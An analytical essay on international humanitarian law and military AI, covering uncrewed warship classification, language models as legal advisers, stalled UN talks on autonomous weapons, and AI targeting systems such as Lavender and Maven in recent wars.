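On November 22, 2026, Ukrainian sea drones sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* in the Libyan port of Benghazi, more than 1,000 miles from the front in southern Ukraine. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea*, cite an Associated Press report that two drones hit the ship and defenders destroyed at least four others. Jassem (2026), in *Russia-Ukraine war increasingly expanding out to sea*, counted 54 attacks on ships in the Black Sea and Mediterranean between July and late November, up from 11 in the first half of the year.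 These figures do not show how many of the attacks involved sea drones.

A vice-president of Libya's Presidential Council called the Benghazi attack "a declaration of war against the Libyan state", as Cook (2026) reported in *Libya rages at Ukraine over ship strike*. Ukraine's foreign minister called it legitimate self-defense, according to gCaptain's *Ukraine Insists Attack on Russian Ships in Libya was Self-Defense* (2026). Schmitt and McLaughlin (2026), in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port*, concluded that the attack violated the law of neutrality and would have done so anywhere else in Libya's territorial sea.

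That conclusion does not seem to depend on how the law classifies sea drones. A missile or a crewed torpedo boat would presumably have broken the same rule, because the problem was where Ukraine attacked. This is some evidence that classification has been less urgent than Lewis feared. It could still matter if, for example, a neutral state captured a drone that was only passing through its waters.

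Rescue is a problem however an uncrewed vessel is classified. The Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures after a naval engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked and wounded. A small uncrewed boat full of explosives cannot pick up survivors, as a crewed ship sometimes can, so it is unclear what measures are "possible" for a state that sent nothing else. States planned to discuss search and rescue in February 2026, in talks on naval warfare described in the ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026).

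### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

The United States has taken the broad position that neither a warship's officer nor its crew has to be aboard. Its navy's handbook for commanders allows a warship to be "remotely commanded, crewed, and operated." The *Newport Manual*, a guide to naval warfare by an international group of experts, takes the same view. Its second edition, published by the US Naval War College in 2025, allows even a vessel that operates independently of human decisions to have its officer and crew ashore or on another ship, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

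But the remote-controlled, expendable explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine have used count as weapons under the *Newport Manual*. The Corsairs at Bandar Abbas would apparently be weapons too, although a Corsair on patrol might be a warship.

*From technology to law* criticizes this approach because expendability is not part of the Convention's definition of a warship. It also rejects the American position on crews. It accepts that a commander may be ashore but argues that the crew must be physically aboard, and that a fully uncrewed craft can therefore only be a weapon. The criticism about expendability is fair. The argument about crews is less convincing, because the Convention does not expressly require either the commander or the crew to be aboard, and it seems odd to infer that requirement for the crew but not for the commander. The best support for the argument is the word "manned",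 which nobody in 1982 would have applied to an empty ship.

Other governments have been less definite. Britain's defense ministry favored a broad reading in evidence to the House of Lords in 2021, according to Marine Technology News. Australia classes remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. Ukraine usually refers to its Maguras as drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships.

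Experts also disagree about whether to count certain uncrewed systems as warships. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* describes "considerable opposition" to doing so among the specialists who have been updating the San Remo Manual of 1994, which has influenced naval doctrine around the world. The update entered a new phase with an expert meeting in September 2025, announced in the Sanremo Institute's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*.

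States do not always have to decide whether an uncrewed vessel is a warship. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes proposals for reporting international transfers of armed uncrewed craft, either as a subcategory alongside crewed vessels or in a separate category. A government could then disclose how many it had sold without answering that question.

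### Legal advice from software

Lewis's fourth area was software that might help a lawyer advise a navy about these boats. In 2020 he described systems that represent legal concepts in a form a computer can process, and use court decisions, submissions and legal memos to generate assessments. A programmer could, for instance, encode the definition of a warship as a list of conditions. The program might check the boat's markings and its officer's commission against official records. But before it could check the crew, someone would have to decide the disputed question of whether a crew may be ashore.

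Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text, so nobody needs to encode the rules. If a lawyer asked one whether the boat was a warship, it might give the American answer, since so much English-language writing on naval law is American. That would be sound advice for a US commander but perhaps not for an Australian one. A better model would describe the disagreement between governments, but the lawyer would still need to know their own government's position, which may not be public.

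Lewis worried that lawyers might be reduced to "validating decisions arrived at by others through computational procedures." This could happen unintentionally. If a commander already has an assessment that an attack is lawful, a lawyer with ten minutes to review it will probably look for mistakes in its reasoning and may never ask what it left out. In the terms Lewis later adopted with Sweeney, that lawyer may not be exercising cognitive agency.

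He also argued that computation had already changed the practice of IHL, whether or not legal advisers ever adopted such software. He cited a dissertation showing that several militaries had long used computer analyses to help make assessments that IHL requires. In a journal article the same year, Lewis (2020) wrote that armed forces had already used such tools for tasks including judgments about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

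In a proportionality assessment before an airstrike, for example, analysts may use software to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. The estimate cannot establish whether those deaths would be excessive, because that also depends on the military advantage. But it gives the lawyer a number to start from, and the lawyer can easily overlook harm that the software does not model.

### The 2015 ruling

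Lewis ended the essay with a 2015 case in which a US appeals court reasoned that a person doing tasks "that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practicing law. He acknowledged that the case was far removed from IHL and suggested only that it might be a useful starting point.

The case, *Lola v. Skadden*, was about overtime pay. David Lola, a lawyer on a temporary contract, had reviewed documents for a large law firm. He alleged that he had only looked for search terms, sorted documents into preset categories and sometimes blacked out passages. American labor rules do not require overtime pay for practicing lawyers, so he argued that this work was not the practice of law, and the court allowed his claim to proceed. Both sides had accepted the point about machines at the hearing, so the judges did not need to defend it at length.

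The analogy fits Lewis's worry about validation fairly well. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. The ruling suggests that an adviser who only confirms that the software has produced a result is not doing a lawyer's work, and a state could hardly meet its duty just by calling that person a legal adviser.

The ruling is much less useful as a general test because it defines legal practice by what machines cannot do. In 2015 it was reasonable to assume that a task a machine could do entirely by itself required no legal judgment, but a language model can now write a competent memo on proportionality. Taken literally, the court's test would mean that a human who wrote the same memo unaided was not practicing law, which is absurd. A better test would be whether a person exercised legal judgment and will answer for the advice.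 This is closer to Lewis and Sweeney's 2025 position, which distinguishes performing a task from administering the obligation it serves.

### Should military lawyers use language models?

In April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, Lewis wrote that, as far as he could discern, few if any people who gave advice on IHL were racing to adopt technologies that automate it. His remark is too old to describe current practice. The systems he described would have needed specialists to build them, but a lawyer can now ask a general-purpose model a question about IHL. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The launch does not show that Pentagon lawyers use these models for advice on IHL, and armies seldom publish such advice.

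One argument for using the models is that specialists are scarce. James Kraska, who co-wrote the *Newport Manual*, wrote for the Lieber Institute that the law of naval warfare combines four overlapping bodies of law, and that very few people are expert in it, even in the United States and allied countries. A model could quickly find the relevant treaties and manuals, or an argument the lawyer had missed. This would help small states most, as they may have no naval specialist. Many of the sources are public, so a lawyer can check the model's output against them.

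The same scarcity makes the models risky, because a lawyer who does not know the field will find it harder to spot an answer that is plausible but wrong. The facts of an operation are also often secret, and a model that lacks them may give good general advice that is wrong for the case. A commander in a hurry might consult the model and skip the lawyer, which would be worse than what Lewis feared because nobody with legal training would even validate the result.

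In his journal article, Lewis also wrote that responsibility arguably requires people to be able to reconstruct what went into a system, how it worked, what came out and who chose to use it. Lawyers could do part of this by keeping a record of their questions and the model's answers, but the record would not show why the model answered as it did.

The models seem most useful for research and for testing a lawyer's draft, where somebody can check the output against a source. A model could collect every published position on uncrewed warships in an afternoon, but it could not decide which position the lawyer's government should take.

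## Is the wider frame better than a focus on weapons?

By 2020, governments had stated many positions on autonomous weapons in Geneva but were deadlocked. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a binding treaty to ensure "meaningful human control" over the weapons' critical functions (selecting and attacking targets). Other states, including the United States, thought existing IHL was sufficient. Some of them also expected autonomous functions to protect civilians by making attacks more precise.

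Lewis described this deadlock in his journal article that year. He noted that the two sides shared some principles, such as that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. But they disagreed about whether the law needed a new rule, and people disputed whether the proposed rules were specific enough.

The Geneva expert group's mandate covered weapons and, in certain respects, the conduct of hostilities more broadly. Lewis listed background difficulties such as different ideas of human control, the complexity of the technology, and secrecy and mistrust among states, but he did not blame the deadlock on the mandate. He objected to what the mandate left out. In *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (2020), he wrote that states had mostly concentrated on weapons, means and methods of warfare,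 and that partly for this reason they rarely considered other far-reaching uses of AI.

Lewis proposed three pathways that states and others could follow in the meantime: forming and publishing legal positions, taking measures to govern their own conduct, and trying to influence the conduct of others. A state might, for example, publish its view on whether software may recommend internment, require its own officers to record their reasons, and refuse to share biometric data with an ally that does not require the same. Lewis thought none of the three pathways was sufficient by itself but each was arguably necessary.

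A state can start on all three pathways without anyone else's consent, which is an advantage in a deadlock, but a reluctant state can also ignore them. Progress on the first pathway seems to have been slow, since Lewis and Sweeney were still asking states to publish their positions in 2025.

### What states have done since 2020

The weapons talks continued and for a while seemed to make progress. In 2023, states told the expert group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and repeatedly revised a draft. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

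The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report contains a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons on which 128 countries agreed, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). States now have the common description they lacked in 2016, when Lewis and his colleagues complained about definitions. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft version "a workable and principled definition". But states have evidently agreed on a description without agreeing on what to do about the weapons. Turkey, in a statement in a UN transcript, called the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, and denied that the references to control and human judgment set any new legal standard.

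That became clear in November, when the parties to the CCW met for a review conference. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules, and midway through the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) described how the proposal shrank in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He was not a neutral observer, since his newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that favors a treaty.

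The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It later became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the text contained neither. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

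Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the nations set 2028 as the date for a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

Lewis's account of the deadlock has therefore held up well, but his claim that states neglected everything but weapons is now less accurate, because governments have also begun to discuss military AI in general. They have issued a political declaration on its responsible use and held a series of summits. Under a UN General Assembly resolution, states and other participants were invited to informal exchanges on "AI in the military domain" in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence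 in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch notes that the phrase covers everything from logistics and training to command systems and autonomous weapons. It criticizes the earlier declarations for vague talk of "responsibility" that may obscure what the law already requires.

Lewis changed his complaint accordingly. In July 2026, Lewis and Wiheba wrote that multilateral discussions had focused on autonomous weapons, targeting, cyber operations and battlefield decision support. They thought states had given "far less attention" to whether they themselves might rely on AI for humanitarian activities. The main contrast had shifted from weapons versus other uses of AI in 2020 to military operations versus humanitarian work in 2026. The 2026 paper was about humanitarian activities, so it does not show that detention or legal advice had received enough attention in the meantime.

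The remaining gap appears even in fairly broad statements. On November 24, 2026, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that humans must keep control over the conduct of hostilities, whatever weapons, technologies or methods armies use (ICRC 2026). That principle covers software that recommends targets, but not clearly software that recommends whom to intern, because internment is not part of the conduct of hostilities.

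### When a human makes the final decision

Two recent wars have involved tools that a definition of autonomous weapons can leave out. Human Rights Watch documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, some of them involving AI, and said they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its briefing lists Israel's Harpy drone under "autonomy", but lists two other Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel, under "insight" because they draw inferences from data to classify people or objects.

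In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that one officer had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

The other case is the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The United States has described using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in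 24 hours. That averages more than one every minute and a half, but many people could have reviewed targets at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. The public evidence does not establish whether AI contributed to the deaths.

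Even if it did, Maven would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. The CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A drone still qualifies even if a person has set the parameters of its targets in advance. But a program that only recommends a target does not qualify, because it does not engage anything and a human has to approve the strike, which may be carried out with a conventional missile.

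The sentence in the draft does not specify how much a person has to do to intervene, so a lawyer could argue that a nominal 20-second approval should not count. Even then, it would be difficult to call a database, an officer and an aircraft one "functionally integrated" weapon.

IHL's rules on attacks apply however an army chooses its targets, so they still cover the use of a targeting program that falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use AI to shorten the time for checking targets and then use lack of time as an excuse. But a new rule written only for autonomous weapons would not apply to the program. A treaty could require meaningful human control over a drone that kills one person without affecting a program that recommends a thousand targets a day.

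This is good evidence for the broad 2016 concept, which covers targeting software whether or not a person makes the decision. It is weaker evidence for the four areas Lewis chose in 2020. Three of them (detention, relief and uncrewed vessels) have little to do with an officer approving a list of targets for airstrikes. The fourth, legal advice, is closely connected because a military lawyer may have to assess those strikes.

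### Is the concept too broad to guide a rule?

A legislator who wanted to prohibit or license "war algorithms" would have to write one rule for a missile battery, a bail score and a supply scheduler. Any rule strict enough for the missile battery would be absurdly strict for the scheduler. Human Rights Watch similarly says that the phrase "AI in the military domain" covers many uses that call for distinct responses, so it wants states to begin with those of greatest humanitarian concern.

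The best reply is that lawyers would use the concept only to decide what to examine, and would draw the requirements from existing obligations. In his journal article, Lewis showed how this might work. Additional Protocol I requires a party to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Lewis derived ten "specific attributes" from that rule. People must be able to cancel the attack and to suspend it. They must also be able to discern the target's status, the different kinds of civilian harm and the military advantage, and to evaluate whether the harm would be excessive. He suggested that using AI in an attack might arguably be unlawful if even one of these attributes were missing.

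This test applies equally to an autonomous drone and to a conventional missile aimed with the help of software. For instance, if nobody can call the missile back or redirect it after launch, the party would need to consider that before firing. The test does not apply to a supply scheduler, because scheduling supplies is not an attack, so the breadth of the original concept is not a problem. Lewis leaves open how far AI may help make the judgments on his list, which is often the hardest part.

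The reply works for lawyers who apply existing law, but it also suggests that the term "war algorithm" adds little. In the same article, Lewis assumed a wide definition of AI-related technologies. According to its summary, his later chapter for a Cambridge volume is about "AI-related tools and techniques" in warfighting, detention and humanitarian services, and in it Lewis argues that current law essentially presupposes human legal agents. The broad scope of the 2016 proposal has lasted better than its name, and the UN talks have adopted yet another phrase.

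Another objection is that Lewis and his colleagues proposed to look beyond weapons in the 2016 briefing but then mostly analyzed weapons. Lewis's journal article has the same tendency. It lists detention, humanitarian services and uncrewed vessels, but the two IHL obligations it analyzes concern distinction and precautions in attack, and its example of a war crime is the bombardment of undefended towns. One might conclude that the other areas raise few legal questions worth a separate study.

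The later papers are a good answer to that. Lewis and Sweeney's list of the mental steps in internment includes several that a study of weapons would never cover, such as deciding whether detaining a particular person is absolutely necessary. Lewis and Wiheba did similar work on relief. Their second example, after facial recognition, is an officer who is considering using a model to forecast hunger, predict where people will flee and choose routes for aid convoys. The officer has to decide whether to treat its forecasts as background information, as recommendations to follow unless there is a reason not to, or as effectively final. If the model's data is old, food might go to the wrong region, even if the officer fully intended to comply with the law.

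These questions are useful, but the detailed work came nine or ten years after the briefing, and few uses of such systems have been publicly documented so far.

### Should weapons come first?

Campaigners for a weapons treaty can argue that killing is the gravest thing an army does with software, and that lawyers should use their limited time where they might get a binding rule. After the expert group's last session, Human Rights Watch judged the adopted text "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Nothing comparable exists for software used in detention or aid distribution.

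The argument about gravity is a stronger reason to study targeting than to study autonomous weapons. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armies have in some cases used drones that can strike independently but have not deployed them widely. Armies already use software to recommend targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots have responded by calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, in addition to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Two of the best-known campaigners against these weapons therefore want rules for decision-support systems too, which makes it hard to maintain that the category of autonomous weapons covers the gravest harm.

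It is still unclear how much attention detention and relief deserve. People can be interned for years without justification, and a mistake in distributing food can kill. But nobody has published a comparison of the harm AI does in these areas with the harm it does in attacks, and the better-documented cases involve attacks. Lewis did not claim that AI did more harm in detention and relief. Few people have studied these areas, and that can be reason enough to do so, because it makes another paper on internment more useful than another on drones.

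The November conference makes a treaty look less attainable than it did in September, at least within the CCW. Its supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without waiting for the countries that objected. Supporters might also turn to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates the level of support there, though a vote for a resolution is not a promise to join a treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier bans and might well stay out of this one.

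A focus on weapons is better for drafting a treaty. States could define mines and cluster munitions in a treaty and then destroy them. Autonomous weapons are harder to define, but states have at least produced a description, which took them about a decade. It would be a mistake to start again with every algorithm that can be used in a war.

A wider agenda might even help states that want no treaty at all. They could insist that the talks cover detention, logistics and relief before anyone drafts a rule on weapons, or point to a general discussion of military AI as proof that they are doing something. This risk is an inference from the talks, not a documented criticism of Lewis. In Løvold's account of November, opponents of a treaty gained a good deal by adding alternatives to the text, and a wider range of subjects would give them more to add.

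States can avoid much of this by keeping the discussions separate. The Human Rights Watch briefing for the June exchanges leaves out autonomous weapons because the organization already wants a separate treaty on them. The consensus rule was enough for Russia to prevent negotiations in November, even without a wider agenda.

Lewis anticipated a related criticism, that by concentrating on responsibility under existing obligations he might seem to be ignoring calls for new ones. He replied that working out in detail what the law already requires would help states see whether it is sufficient, whatever their position on a treaty. The reply is fair if states do the detailed work. Otherwise, a government could publish a short statement that existing law is enough, claim to have followed the first of Lewis's pathways, and change nothing.

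### The double black box

Neither frame solves the "double black box" problem, the combination of opaque software and military secrecy that Deeks describes in a 2025 book of that title. Addressing only the opacity or only the secrecy is not enough, because an army might publish its rules for using a program that nobody can explain, or use a fairly simple program and refuse to disclose that it exists.

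Human Rights Watch distinguishes several ways a system can be opaque to its operators. The software may not produce reasoning that a human can read, and its users may not know what data went into it. Sensors, classifiers and screens may interact in ways that no one could see by examining each alone. Secrecy rules or a supplier's commercial rights may restrict information, and the army may have kept poor records or given its staff too little training and time. Better engineering might help with the first few of these problems, but it cannot remove secrecy rules.

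In his journal article, Lewis asked for almost the opposite. He argued that applying the law of state responsibility arguably requires that outsiders can scrutinize a use of AI and tell when a breach began and whether it is continuing. Suppose a state uses a faulty program to choose targets for a month. If nobody can connect the first unlawful strike to the program, nobody can say whether the later strikes continued the same wrong, or demand that the state stop using the program. Practice is far from this standard, as the Minab strike showed. Even the head of a company whose model was reportedly part of the system did not know whether the model had played a role.

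People affected by some of the systems in the wider frame are in a better position to ask questions than survivors of an airstrike, who may never learn that an algorithm was involved. A civilian whom a state has interned under the Fourth Geneva Convention has a right to have the decision reconsidered, and the reviewing body can ask whether software influenced it. A family refused food at a distribution site knows that somebody refused it, and an aid agency can take up the complaint. These examples help answer a skeptic who could say that the wider frame makes matters worse by adding more secret systems to those that lawyers already cannot inspect.

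How useful these openings are depends on the people who use them. A review board that accepts "the system flagged him" as a reason for internment will learn little about the system. Even without a new treaty, the board could refuse to uphold an internment until someone gives a reason it can examine.
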